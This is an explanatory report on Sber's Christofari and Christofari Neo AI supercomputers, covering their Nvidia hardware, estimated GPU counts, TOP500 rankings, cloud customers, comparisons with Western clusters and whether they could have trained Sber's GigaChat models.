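# Christofari and Christofari Neo: Sber's AI supercomputers in Russia

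## What are Christofari and Christofari Neo?

Christofari and Christofari Neo are Russian supercomputers for training artificial-intelligence models. They belong to Sber, the banking and technology group around Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. The Russian government holds a majority stake in Sberbank. Sber opened the first machine to customers in December 2019 and the second in December 2021. It built both from servers made by the American chip company Nvidia, and it rents out time on the supercomputers through its cloud subsidiary, SberCloud, which is now called Cloud.ru.

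Sber, a bank, used its supercomputers for its own services and to sell computing to others. By November 2019 it was already running voice recognition and automated customer service on Christofari, according to bne IntelliNews' *Sberbank to create AI alliance, launches supercomputer* (2019). Sber was adding cloud, e-commerce and cyber-security businesses because, it said, the margins of traditional banks were shrinking. In 2020 it dropped the word "bank" from its logo. It added the second supercomputer, Christofari Neo, because demand for AI computing inside and outside the group had exceeded expectations, according to a Reuters article carried by the Cyprus Mail.

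### Some terms

Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. A graphics processing unit (GPU) suits this work because it does thousands of these calculations at once, far more than an ordinary processor with a few dozen cores. Nvidia sells GPUs individually and in complete servers called DGX, which combine eight or sixteen GPUs with ordinary processors, memory, storage and network ports. In a supercomputer built from these servers, each server is one node.

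Training a large model on a single node would take far too long, so engineers divide the work among many nodes. In the most common arrangement, each node processes its own share of the training data, and after each step all the nodes must exchange the corrections they have calculated before any can continue. The GPUs sit idle during this exchange, so both Christofari machines use InfiniBand, a type of network with high speeds and very short delays.

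Speed is usually measured in petaflop/s, where one petaflop/s is a million billion arithmetic operations per second. The figure means little without the precision, which is the number of bits the machine uses to store each number. Scientific simulations generally need 64 bits, because rounding errors pile up over billions of steps. Linpack, the test behind the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers, also uses 64 bits. It times the solution of a large system of linear equations. Neural networks tolerate rounding much better, and most training uses 16 bits or fewer.

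The DGX-2, the server used in the first Christofari, is much faster at low-precision arithmetic than at 64-bit arithmetic. *NVIDIA DGX-2*, a documentation page from IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre, gives its 64-bit speed as 130 teraflop/s (0.13 petaflop/s). The server reaches 1,920 teraflop/s, almost fifteen times as much, on its GPUs' tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply small blocks of low-precision numbers. Sber advertised both Christofari machines by their Linpack results of 6.7 and 11.95 petaflop/s, which measure 64-bit arithmetic and not the kind of work it mainly bought them for.

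### The two machines

Sber's chief executive, Herman Gref, and its chief technology officer, David Rafalovsky, presented Christofari on 8 November 2019 at AI Journey, an AI conference in Moscow. President Putin attended, according to East-West Digital News' *Sberbank makes AI-oriented supercomputer available to organizations “of any size”*. The supercomputer is named after Nikolai Christofari, who became the first customer of Russia's savings bank in 1841. According to Sber's announcement, carried by Finextra, Sber built the machine with Nvidia, using DGX-2 nodes with Tesla V100 GPUs, and customers would get access from 12 December.

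A DGX-2 holds sixteen V100 GPUs, which date from 2017. The server also has two 24-core Intel processors, 1.5 terabytes of system memory and eight network ports of 100 gigabits per second each (Nvidia, 2018). Each V100 has 32 gigabytes of its own memory, for a total of 512 gigabytes. A model and the intermediate results of its training have to fit in GPU memory, so a model too large for one GPU has to be split across several.

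Inside the box, switching chips let any GPU exchange data with any other at 300 gigabytes per second, twelve times the speed of PCIe, the standard connection inside computers, according to IT4Innovations. Traffic between boxes is slower, with all sixteen GPUs sharing the eight ports, which together carry 100 gigabytes per second in each direction. The network is InfiniBand EDR, the 100-gigabit generation, from Mellanox, which Nvidia bought in 2020.

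Rafalovsky presented Christofari Neo at the same conference two years later, on 11 November 2021. Sber's announcement, reprinted in Financial IT's *Sber Presents Its New Supercomputer, Christofari Neo* (2021), gave a Linpack speed of 11.95 petaflop/s. ICT.Moscow's *Sberbank Presents its Second Supercomputer Christofari Neo* (2021) reported that customers could use the machine from 1 December. Christofari Neo's nodes are DGX A100 servers, each with eight A100 GPUs, which succeeded the V100 in 2020.

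A DGX A100 has half as many GPUs as a DGX-2, but each is much faster. Slides by the Nvidia architect Mike Houston give the server a peak of 5 petaflop/s for AI work, compared with 2 petaflop/s on the DGX-2 data sheet. The figure of 5 overstates the improvement because it assumes that the GPU can skip zeros in the model's weights; without that shortcut, the peak is about 2.5. Houston's slides also show network ports of 200 gigabits per second, double the older speed. Sber chose the A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, two and a half times as much as the V100 in Christofari, and said that this would let customers work with large models and data sets. Christofari remained available to customers alongside the new machine, and SberCloud connected both to the same software.

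### How many GPUs they hold

Neither launch announcement gave an exact number of GPUs, but it can be calculated from the number of "cores" that TOP500 publishes for every machine. For a GPU system, this is the number of CPU cores plus the number of GPU multiprocessors, which are blocks of small arithmetic units. A V100 has 5,120 of these units, according to Nvidia's data sheet, and an A100 has 6,912, according to South Ural State University's hardware list. Both GPUs have 64 units per multiprocessor, so a V100 has 80 multiprocessors and an A100 has 108.

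For Christofari, the sum runs as follows:

- One DGX-2 counts as 2 × 24 + 16 × 80 = 1,328 cores.
- TOP500 lists 99,600 cores, and 99,600 ÷ 1,328 = 75 servers.
- 75 servers with 16 GPUs each hold 1,200 V100s.

For Christofari Neo:

- One DGX A100 counts as 2 × 64 + 8 × 108 = 992 cores.
- TOP500 lists 98,208 cores, and 98,208 ÷ 992 = 99 servers.
- 99 servers with 8 GPUs each hold 792 A100s.

Both divisions give whole numbers, which would be unlikely if the method were wrong. The method can also be checked directly against Nvidia's own DGX SuperPOD, which Nvidia says has 96 DGX-2H servers (a faster variant of the DGX-2 with the same number of cores) with 1,536 V100s in total. TOP500 lists it with 127,488 cores, and dividing by 1,328 gives exactly 96, the number of servers.

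The method counts only the servers that took part in the Linpack run, so it cannot show how many Sber installed. An owner may leave some out as spares or because customers are using them. For Neo the difference is probably small. Data Center Dynamics reported that SberCloud spoke of "more than 700" A100s, and a company with more than 800 would presumably have said so. In a conference talk two years later, *Суперкомпьютеры в облаке* ("Supercomputers in the cloud"), Cloud.ru's head of supercomputers, Alexander Naumov (2023), listed 495 petaflop/s of "special AI performance" beneath Neo's Linpack result. That is 99 times Nvidia's catalogue figure of 5 petaflop/s per server, so it was calculated rather than measured, but it does suggest that the company counts 99 servers. Christofari's launch announcement does not allow a similar check, so 1,200 GPUs is best read as a minimum for the machine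 at the time of its test.

### Site, cost and power

Christofari reportedly occupies one machine room in Sberbank's data centre at Skolkovo, a technology park in Moscow. The building, which the bank opened in December 2017, measures about 33,000 square metres and has 20 equipment rooms and space for up to 24,000 servers (Skolkovo, 2017). Sber did not name a site for Neo when it announced the system.

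Sber did not disclose the cost of the first machine, bne IntelliNews reported, and it gave no price for the second at the launch. Rafalovsky told Reuters only that Sber could keep investing hundreds of millions of dollars in technology, which includes far more than the two supercomputers.

Power draw is also undisclosed. TOP500 leaves the column blank for both machines, and TOP500 (2026) still shows a zero for Christofari in the June 2026 list. Two foreign systems allow an estimate because they use the same server models and their owners reported power. They are Artemis, owned by the Emirati company Group 42, and HiPerGator AI at the University of Florida.

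| System | Server | Number of servers | Power (kW) | kW per server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artemis | DGX-2 | 81 | 673 | 8.3 |
| Christofari | DGX-2 | 75 | about 620 (estimate) | 8.3 (assumed) |
| HiPerGator AI | DGX A100 | 140 | 583 | 4.2 |
| Christofari Neo | DGX A100 | 99 | about 410 (estimate) | 4.2 (assumed) |

The server counts in the table come from the same division of cores as before. Together the two Sber machines would draw roughly one megawatt under a Linpack load, plus power for cooling. At Nvidia's maximum ratings of 10 kilowatts for a DGX-2 and 6.5 for a DGX A100, the servers would draw at most about 1.4 megawatts. Both figures are small for a large data centre. Data Center Map's *Sberbank MegaData Center Skolkovo* lists a capacity of up to 35 megawatts for that site. Electricity and floor space would not have stopped Sber from building a system many times larger.

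### Who used them, and how

Sber's own teams used both machines before customers did. The bank used Christofari for its call centres, and two of the group's units, SberDevices and Sber AI, had pilot access to Neo. SberDevices used both machines to train models in the ruGPT-3 family, which generate Russian text.

Christofari opened to outside customers on 12 December 2019 with an introductory offer of 100 minutes on the whole machine for 100 roubles. East-West Digital News' *Sberbank and SberCloud launch Russia's fastest supercomputer* quotes Rafalovsky as hoping the offer would show customers how simple the service was to use. The offer was more a demonstration than a bargain, since ICT.Moscow's *Christofari* mentions a limit of 10 gigabytes of data, which 1,200 GPUs could process quickly.

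A year later Sber launched ML Space, a fuller service that runs on the machine. Customers use this web platform to store and prepare data, train a model on as many GPUs as the job needs and then run the finished model, paying only for what they use. In Financial IT's *Sber Develops ML Space, One of World's Most Affordable Cloud Solutions*, Rafalovsky gave starting prices of 12 kopecks per minute for preparing data and training on ordinary processors, and 5 kopecks per second (180 roubles an hour) for running a trained model on a GPU. He called this "incredibly cheap", but the quoted prices give little idea of what a long training run on hundreds of GPUs would cost. Finextra's *Sber unveils cloud-based AI model training platform* reported that Sber and some of its partners were already using the platform before it opened to others.

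The intended customers included non-specialists. In an interview for NetApp's *AI and ML supercomputing for the masses*, SberCloud's technology chief, Fedor Prokhorov, described a graphical interface and a feature that lets users build a model without writing code. Prokhorov's examples of actual use included oil and gas companies that modelled geology, financial firms that modelled markets, and a free service that looked for signs of COVID-19 in lung scans. Universities received computing time as grants. Prokhorov did not say how much of the machines' time went to outside users rather than Sber's own teams. In 2021, Sber released ML Space Private, a version of the toolkit that works without a full connection to SberCloud, for firms that could not send sensitive data to a bank's cloud.

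Naumov called it a myth that the layers of cloud software slow down a supercomputer rented in this way. He cited the Linpack benchmark, on which Christofari reached about 75 per cent of its theoretical peak and Neo 80 per cent. The TOP500 figures partly support him. Artemis reached 77 per cent with the same servers as Christofari, and Nvidia's Cambridge-1 reached 80 per cent with the same servers as Neo, so Sber's engineers had evidently assembled the hardware as well as anybody else. But a Linpack run gives one job the whole machine, so it does not show the speed a customer gets when sharing it.

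ML Space outlived the SberCloud name. Cloud.ru still offered it under terms of service dated November 2025.

### What Nvidia supplied and what Sber supplied

Sber bought a ready supercomputer design from Nvidia and NetApp, an American maker of data storage, because getting a machine quickly mattered more than saving money. Prokhorov said in the NetApp interview that the company had also considered assembling one from smaller components, which might have been somewhat cheaper. The first machine took six months from the idea to the opening, and the second took four and a half.

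To achieve that speed, Sber relied heavily on foreign suppliers. Nvidia supplied the GPUs and the finished servers that held them, and its subsidiary Mellanox made the first machine's network. Nvidia also makes much of the software needed for training, including the drivers, the CUDA tools for programming the GPUs, and the library that lets GPUs in different servers exchange results. NetApp supplied storage. TOP500 lists Nvidia as the manufacturer of both systems and SberCloud as the site.

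Sber provided the money, the building, the staff and ML Space, the software that customers use. ML Space is listed in the official register of Russian software, and Sber had Christofari licensed to handle personal data, which much of the work for a bank or hospital would require. Replacing the hardware would be harder than moving Sber's software to other machines, and Sber's engineering work on the system doesn't enable it to make GPUs or spare parts for them. By September 2023, Naumov's slides listed the departure of Western vendors among the company's difficulties, with a note that its engineers now repaired the vendors' hardware themselves.

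## How do they rank, and how large are they beside Western clusters?

In November 2026, Christofari Neo ranked 181st on the TOP500 list and Christofari 273rd. Both have fallen because faster machines have joined the list; their Linpack scores, 11.95 and 6.67 petaflop/s, have not changed. In the 16-bit arithmetic used for AI training, the two together equal about 400 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Microsoft had a cluster about 36 times that size in 2023.

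### What Linpack measures

In Linpack, a computer solves a system of N equations with N unknowns. The standard method, Gaussian elimination, uses one equation to remove an unknown from all the others, then repeats this with the next unknown. It takes about ⅔N³ additions and multiplications. Dividing that number by the running time gives the measured speed, which TOP500 calls Rmax. The owner chooses N, and engineers tend to pick a problem that just fills the memory. Larger problems usually give better scores because the GPUs spend more of their time calculating and less exchanging data.

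Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), who compile the TOP500, list the number of equations each machine solved (N) in their June 2026 data file. Christofari solved 2,208,000 equations, which takes about 7 billion billion operations, or 18 minutes at its measured speed. Neo solved 2,889,216 in about 22 minutes. Each machine's rank is therefore based on a single run of less than half an hour. At eight bytes per number, the coefficients take up 39 terabytes on Christofari and 67 on Neo. These totals are close to the full memory of 1,200 V100s and 792 A100s respectively, which supports the GPU counts calculated from the core numbers.

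Rpeak is the speed the hardware would reach if every arithmetic unit worked in every clock cycle. No real program reaches this speed; the Chinese machine LineShine, first on the list since June 2026, reaches about 80 per cent of it, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Rpeak is also inexact, because TOP500 calculates it from the advertised clock rate and warns that chips can run faster. TOP500 lists 8.79 petaflop/s for Christofari, but the Czech centre IT4Innovations' figure of 130 teraflop/s per DGX-2 would give its 75 servers a peak of 9.75 petaflop/s. Christofari reaches 76 per cent of its peak on TOP500's figure and 68 per cent on the Czech one.

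### The ranks since 2019

| List | Christofari (Rmax 6.67, Rpeak 8.79) | Christofari Neo (Rmax 11.95, Rpeak 14.91) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 29th | – |
| November 2021 | 72nd | 43rd |
| June 2026 | 257th | 167th |
| November 2026 | 273rd | 181st |

The June 2026 ranks come from TOP500's data file, although TOP500's website has since shown Christofari one place higher, at 256th. The November ranks come from OpenNET's *Опубликована 68 редакция рейтинга самых высокопроизводительных суперкомпьютеров* (2026), a Russian report on the new list. Its June ranks for both Sber machines match TOP500's file, so its November ranks are probably right.

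Christofari fell 43 places on the TOP500 list in its first two years. In November 2021, 100th place required a score of 4.79 petaflop/s. Five years later it required 22.74 petaflop/s, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). That is more than the scores of Sber's two systems combined.

The decline has recently slowed because fewer new systems are joining the list, not because of any change by Sber. TOP500 (2026) counted only 27 new systems in November 2026, the fewest it has ever recorded, but Neo still lost 14 places and Christofari 16. The 500th machine scored 2.86 petaflop/s, about 7 per cent more than in June. If the threshold kept rising at that pace, Christofari would drop off the list in about six years, when it was about thirteen years old, and Neo in about ten, when it was about fifteen.

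### Was Neo Russia's fastest supercomputer?

Sberbank advertised the first Christofari in 2019 as offering a speed "unprecedented for Russia", and the claim was right, since East-West Digital News reported that it was the country's fastest machine. The same claim for Neo was wrong within days, because the TOP500 list from the month of its launch ranked three machines owned by the Russian internet company Yandex above it. DatacenterDynamics' *Sberbank launches the most powerful supercomputer in Russia, Christofari Neo* carries a correction below the original story, naming Yandex's Chervonenkis as a faster machine.

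| Machine | Rank, November 2021 | Rmax (petaflop/s) | A100 GPUs | Rank, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | 19th | 21.53 | 1,592 | 107th |
| Galushkin | 36th | 16.02 | 1,088 | 140th |
| Lyapunov | 40th | 12.81 | 1,096 | 172nd |
| Christofari Neo | 43rd | 11.95 | 792 | 181st |

Lyapunov beat Neo by only 7 per cent in Linpack, with about 38 per cent more GPUs. Lyapunov reached 64 per cent of its theoretical peak and Neo reached 80, so Neo was better tuned for this test. For AI work, the number of GPUs matters more than tuning for Linpack. The three Yandex machines have 3,776 A100s, which gives them almost exactly three times the 16-bit speed of Sber's two.

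The Yandex figures also help estimate how many servers Sber may have left out of its Linpack runs. Yandex's *Supercomputers* lists 199 servers for Chervonenkis, while dividing the machine's TOP500 core count by 992, as for Neo, gives 195. For Lyapunov, OpenNET counts 137 servers, and the same division gives 132. If Sber left out a similar share, its real totals would be 2 to 4 per cent higher than 1,200 and 792 GPUs, too little to affect any comparison below.

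Sber and Yandex owned five of the seven Russian machines on the November 2021 list. The other two, according to RUSSOFT's *Russia Climbs to No.8 in Global Ranking of Supercomputers for Aggregate Performance*, were Moscow State University's Lomonosov-2 (241st) and the telecoms company MTS's Grom (294th). Both have since dropped off the list, leaving the five Sber and Yandex machines, all at least five years old.

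### The attacks of October 2026

In October 2026 Ukrainian drones struck three of Yandex's six Russian data centres within four days. The first attack, on the night of 7 to 8 October, started a fire at Sasovo in the Ryazan region. Yandex suspended operations there, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Yandex Data Center After Wave of Russian Attacks* (2026). The site housed two of the company's three supercomputers, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company's supercomputers* (2026). On 9 October drones hit a data centre in Kaluga. Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex's data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026) reported Yandex's statement that "several modules" there were completely out of action. The third strike, that weekend, shut down the Vladimir site, according to Antoniuk's *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center,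 disrupting digital services across Russia* (2026).

Chervonenkis and Lyapunov stood in Sasovo and Galushkin in Vladimir, so the strikes closed the sites of all three. For more than two weeks Yandex did not say whether the machines had survived. It then announced on Telegram that they were undamaged and that it was already setting them up at new sites, according to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА* (2026). Yandex gave no date for restarting them. Its statement is the only evidence that they survived, and the company has good reason to reassure its customers and shareholders.

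Three weeks after that announcement, TOP500 published its November list with all three machines on it and their scores unchanged. TOP500 records a confirmed test result, not whether the equipment is available today, as a SecurityLab blog post, *Суперкомпьютеры России* (2026), pointed out while the fate of the machines was still unclear.

The same caution applies to Sber. TOP500 ranks Christofari on a benchmark run from 2019 and Neo on one from 2021, and it still lists the owner as SberCloud, a name the company had dropped by 2023. With the Yandex machines switched off, Neo may have become the fastest working Russian machine on the list, five years after the press first called it that. But the list can't show whether all 99 of Neo's servers still run.

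### Two limits of the list for AI

Because Linpack uses 64-bit arithmetic, a machine's score is a poor guide to its speed in AI training. A related test, HPL-MxP, does most of its calculations in lower precision and then refines the answer until it is as accurate as a 64-bit solution. The American machine El Capitan reaches 1.81 exaflop/s (1,810 petaflop/s) in ordinary Linpack and 16.7 exaflop/s in the mixed-precision test, about nine times as much, according to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026). Frontier beats Aurora by a third in ordinary Linpack, but Aurora is slightly ahead in mixed precision, so a machine's TOP500 rank is only a rough guide to its rank for AI.

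Many machines are not on the TOP500 list because submission is voluntary. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) describes the list as the five hundred machines that "happened to submit" results. LineShine, for example, first appeared in June 2026, in first place, but TOP500 gives its year as 2025, so it may well have been running for some months before it was listed.

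The biggest gap in the TOP500 is the machines of large technology companies. Microsoft's Eagle is the only one in the current top ten that belongs to a big cloud company. Открытые системы cites an Epoch AI estimate that five American cloud companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. All American owners together, including government laboratories, account for 37.5 per cent of the total speed on the TOP500. These percentages measure different things at different dates, but a difference that large is hard to explain unless the companies keep most of their machines off the list. They have little reason to submit them, because a Linpack run occupies the whole machine and competitors can judge its size from the result. A Russian owner of newer chips that fall under export controls would have an even stronger reason to stay off the list.

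Neo's 181st place means that at least 180 machines are faster in 64-bit arithmetic. Nobody publishes a count of the clusters that are faster for AI.

### The two machines in AI terms

A fairer measure for AI is the peak speed in 16-bit precision. It follows from the GPU counts and Nvidia's figures for its servers:

- A DGX-2 peaks at 2 petaflop/s with 16 GPUs, so one V100 does 125 teraflop/s. For Christofari, 1,200 × 125 teraflop/s = 150 petaflop/s.
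- A DGX A100 peaks at about 2.5 petaflop/s with 8 GPUs, so one A100 does 312 teraflop/s. For Neo, 792 × 312 teraflop/s = 247 petaflop/s.
- One H100, the GPU that followed the A100 in 2022, does about 989 teraflop/s. The sum of 397 petaflop/s, divided by 0.989, is about 400 H100s.

Christofari contributes about 150 of these H100-equivalents and Neo about 250. Neo's 247 petaflop/s is half the 495 Cloud.ru has quoted, because Cloud.ru's figure assumes the GPUs can skip zeros in the model.

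NeXXt AI Factory, owned by the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, provides a check on the result for Neo. It ranked three places below Neo in June 2026, with 11.30 petaflop/s. A DGX H100 server has two 56-core CPUs and eight H100s with 132 multiprocessors each, so it counts as 2 × 56 + 8 × 132 = 1,168 cores. Fastweb's 36,208 cores correspond to exactly 31 servers, or 248 H100s. Neo's 792 A100s therefore match about 250 H100s in Linpack as well as in 16-bit arithmetic.

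### Beside Western clusters

Dividing core counts the same way gives GPU counts for several large Western machines on the TOP500. The last two columns show how many times larger each is than Christofari and Neo together.

| Machine (owner, year) | GPUs | Rmax (petaflop/s) | H100-equivalents | Ratio in Linpack | Ratio in 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christofari and Neo (Sber, 2019 and 2021) | 1,200 V100 and 792 A100 | 18.62 | 400 | 1 | 1 |
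| Voyager (Microsoft, 2021) | 2,112 A100 | 30.05 | 670 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Selene (Nvidia, 2020) | 4,480 A100 | 63.46 | 1,410 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Eagle (Microsoft, 2023) | 14,400 H100 | 561.2 | 14,400 | 30 | 36 |
| JUPITER Booster (Jülich, Germany, 2025) | 23,536 GH200 | 1,000 | 23,500 | 54 | 59 |

The GH200 in JUPITER combines an ordinary processor with a GPU of the H100's generation, so the table counts each as one H100.

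In 2021 Sber's Christofari Neo was slower than the leading Western clusters but comparable to some others. Selene, then sixth in the world, had 560 DGX A100 servers to Neo's 99 and was 5.3 times as fast in Linpack. Voyager was 2.5 times as fast as Neo. Neo was ahead of Nvidia's Cambridge-1, which had 80 of the same servers, and behind the University of Florida's HiPerGator AI, which had 140.

Comparing single machines makes Sber look stronger than it was, though, because Christofari and Neo were its only machines on the list. In November 2021, Microsoft had five A100 clusters listed, Voyager and four identical Pioneer clusters of 1,312 GPUs each. Together, the five had 7,360 A100s and almost six times the 16-bit speed of Sber's two machines.

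The gap then widened quickly. Eagle appeared two years after Neo and is 36 times as large as both Sber machines combined. The largest AI sites of 2026, such as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, are larger still. Colossus 2 is not in the TOP500's top ten, so its size has to be worked out from estimates of the number and type of its chips. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be about 250 times as large as Sber's two machines combined, and one with a million would be about 2,500 times as large.

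These ratios compare only peak arithmetic, and Sber does better on memory. Its GPUs have about 100 terabytes in total, while 400 H100s with 80 gigabytes each would have 32 terabytes. That helps with storing a large model, although Sber's memory is spread over 1,992 chips in two separate machines.

For a single large training run, Christofari and Neo together are less useful than 400 H100s, partly because their GPUs have slower connections to other servers. Each V100 in Christofari has an average of 50 gigabits per second, because sixteen GPUs share eight ports. An A100 in Neo has 200, and an H100 in a DGX server has 400. Sber would also have to divide the job among five times as many GPUs, which would have to exchange more data over these slower links.

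An H100 can calculate with 8-bit floating-point numbers at twice its 16-bit speed, but the V100 and A100 can't calculate in that format. For a training job that tolerates such low precision, Eagle's advantage over Sber's two machines grows from 36 times to about 72.

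## Which models did they train, and could they train today's GigaChat?

Sber trained its ruGPT-3 language models on Christofari. In 2023 it launched the chatbot GigaChat, whose underlying model it trained on the same types of GPU as those in the two machines. It probably trained today's GigaChat on other hardware. Training the largest version for which the amount of training data is published would take all of Christofari Neo about a year, and the newest version uses a number format that Neo's GPUs can't calculate in.

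### The models of 2020 to 2023

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. ruGPT-3 is Sber's Russian counterpart of OpenAI's GPT-3. Sber states in the notes to its code repository *ru gpts* that it used V100s "on a Christofari Cluster" for all the pretraining, the long main phase of training. The three versions in the table below are therefore not among the ruGPT-3 models that SberDevices trained on Neo. Sber also used Christofari for ruDALL-E, a 2021 model that generates pictures from Russian captions.

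*A Family of Pretrained Transformer Language Models for Russian* (Zmitrovich, Abramov and colleagues, 2023) describes thirteen Sber models and gives training times for most of them. The last row comes from the *ruGPT-3.5 13B* entry on the leaderboard of MERA, a Russian benchmark for language models.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | GPUs and days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ruGPT-3-small | 125 million | 80 billion | 32 V100 for 7 days |
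| ruGPT-3-medium | 355 million | 80 billion | 64 V100 for 16 days |
| ruGPT-3-large | 760 million | 80 billion | 128 V100 for 16 days |
| ruRoBERTa-large | 355 million | 2 trillion | 64 V100 for 21 days |
| FRED-T5-large | 820 million | not given | 160 V100 for 35 days, then 80 A100 for 5 |
| FRED-T5-XL | 1.74 billion | not given | 112 A100 for 45 days |
| ruGPT-3.5 13B | 13 billion | 300 billion (doubtful) | 512 V100 for about 45 days, then 200 A100 for about 20 |

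Sber names the machine only for ruGPT-3, but the other runs fit the two Christofaris well. Each V100 count in the table is a multiple of 16 and each A100 count is a multiple of 8, so every run could have filled whole servers of the kind Sber bought. ruGPT-3.5 would have taken 43 per cent of Christofari for six weeks and then a quarter of Neo for three weeks. According to MERA, Sber used ruGPT-3.5 to train the first version of GigaChat, so this model is the best evidence that the two machines contributed to GigaChat.

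Some of the token counts can't be right. Zmitrovich and colleagues report that ruGPT-3 was trained on a total of 80 billion tokens in four passes over 450 gigabytes of text. Each pass would then contain 20 billion tokens of about 22 bytes, or eleven Russian letters, whereas tokens from Sber's later tokenizers average about four letters. The 80 billion is more likely the count for one pass, which would make the total about 320 billion. For ruGPT-3.5, MERA lists both 300 billion tokens and 300 gigabytes of text, which would leave one byte per token, but a single Russian letter takes two.

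### GigaChat since its launch

*GigaChat Family* (2025) describes the GigaChat team's first design trained from scratch. The model has 20 billion parameters and was trained on 9.5 trillion tokens. The paper mentions problems with communication on "over 256 GPUs" but does not name the GPU or the machine. The team did most of the arithmetic in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that the A100 supports in hardware and the V100 doesn't, so it probably didn't use Christofari, which uses V100s. The team has not published the sizes of the stronger GigaChat 2 Pro and Max.

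The models then became much larger. Hipolito (2025) reported in *Sber unveils open-source AI suite for Russian language & media* that Sber released the weights (the trained parameters) of GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview in November 2025. The model has 702 billion parameters. Sber moved its public assistant to GigaChat Ultra in March 2026, according to MEXC's *Sber Unveils GigaChat, an AI Assistant of the New Generation* (2026). In July, Sber launched GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, a smaller model with 432 billion parameters that it says is better at coding and mathematics, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI*.

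Neither *GigaChat Family* nor the model cards for these releases name Christofari Neo as the training machine. The claim that Neo trained GigaChat is therefore an assumption, which can be tested with arithmetic.

### The compute formula

The number of operations needed to train a language model is roughly

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To predict a token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a sum, which makes two operations. The training program then works backwards through the model to learn from the error. This takes about four more operations per parameter, because the program calculates both how each parameter should change and what error to pass back to the previous layer.

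An ordinary model uses all its parameters to process every token. The recent GigaChats are mixture-of-experts models, which divide most of each layer into many small networks called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token, and the model skips the rest. The 20-billion-parameter GigaChat has 64 such experts in a layer, plus two that process every token, and uses only about 3.3 billion parameters per token. GigaChat 3 Ultra uses 36 billion of its 702 billion.

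The inactive parameters still take up memory. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so GigaChat 3 Ultra's 702 billion parameters would take up about 11 terabytes. Neo's GPUs have 63 terabytes of memory, so the model would fit, and the obstacle is how long training would take.

### Training time on Neo

If a training run achieves 40 per cent of Neo's 16-bit peak of 247 petaflop/s, which is a good result, the machine does about 9.9 × 10¹⁶ useful operations per second, or 3.1 × 10²⁴ in a year. For GigaChat 3 Ultra, SourceForge's *GigaChat 3 Ultra* gives 14 trillion training tokens:

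6 × 36 billion × 14 trillion = 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations

3.0 × 10²⁴ ÷ 9.9 × 10¹⁶ = 31 million seconds, or 354 days

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Time on Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ruGPT-3-large | 760 million | 80 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | 1 hour |
| GigaChat, 20 billion | 3.3 billion | 9.5 trillion | 1.9 × 10²³ | 22 days |
| GigaChat 3 Ultra | 36 billion | 14 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 354 days |
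| GigaChat 3 Ultra, higher count | 36 billion | 20 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 506 days |

If ruGPT-3-large was actually trained on 320 billion tokens, training would take four hours instead of one. Either way it was a small job for Neo, and the 20-billion-parameter GigaChat was a manageable one. Training GigaChat 3 Ultra takes about 8,000 times as many operations as the published figures imply for ruGPT-3-large.

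Sber also didn't have the year it would take to train today's GigaChat on Neo. *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*, salute-developers' notes to Sber's code release, says that DeepSeek V3 inspired the design. The Chinese company DeepSeek published that model at the end of December 2024, about 330 days before Sber released its own. Even if Sber had started training almost at once and used all 99 servers without a break, it would have finished late. Adding Christofari would in theory cut the time to 220 days, but its V100s lack bfloat16 and have much slower connections to other servers.

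Yandex trained a language model with 100 billion parameters in 65 days on 800 A100s, according to AlphaNeural's *yalm 100b*. That cluster was about the size of Neo. Even at full theoretical speed, it could have done only 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, less than half of what it takes to train GigaChat 3 Ultra.

### Where the estimate could be wrong

The token count is the least reliable input because it comes from third parties that disagree. SourceForge gives 14 trillion, while immers.cloud's *GigaChat3-702B-A36B-preview* gives more than 20 trillion. Sber has published only a partial figure, about 5.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text, meaning text written by other models. Training GigaChat 3 Ultra on a single pass through that synthetic text alone would have taken 139 days on Neo. The training data also included books, web pages and code.

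Utilisation could be far from 40 per cent, and is more likely to be lower than higher. Sber's early runs were mostly inefficient. Dividing the operations ruGPT-3-large needed by what its 128 V100s could have done in 16 days gives a utilisation of 2 per cent, or 7 per cent with the larger token count. ruRoBERTa-large reached 29 per cent. For the 20-billion-parameter model, the GigaChat team reported that pretraining emitted 251 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which allows a rough check. At 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, with 30 per cent extra for cooling and other overheads (both assumed here), the computing itself used about 480,000 kilowatt-hours, enough to run Neo for 49 days. The formula gave 22 days, so the real utilisation may have been nearer 20 per cent. At that rate GigaChat 3 Ultra would take almost two years to train on Neo. Even at 100 per cent, which is impossible in practice, it would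 take 142 days.

The salute-developers notes state that Sber trained the model from scratch, without anyone else's initial weights. AI-Radar reported the same of version 3.1, adding that Sber used its own data and computing resources. Starting from existing weights would have saved Sber most of this work, and the design follows DeepSeek's closely enough to raise the suspicion that it did. The claims of independent training come from Sber itself, but they are somewhat credible because Sber has published the model's weights, which other developers can compare with DeepSeek's.

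It is more plausible that Sber reused its own weights. GigaChat 3.1 Ultra has the same number of parameters as the preview, so Sber may have continued training the preview instead of doing a second full training run. Version 3.1 would then have needed little additional compute, but the preview would still have needed a full run. GigaChat 3.5 has a different size and architecture, so Sber could not simply have reused the older weights for it.

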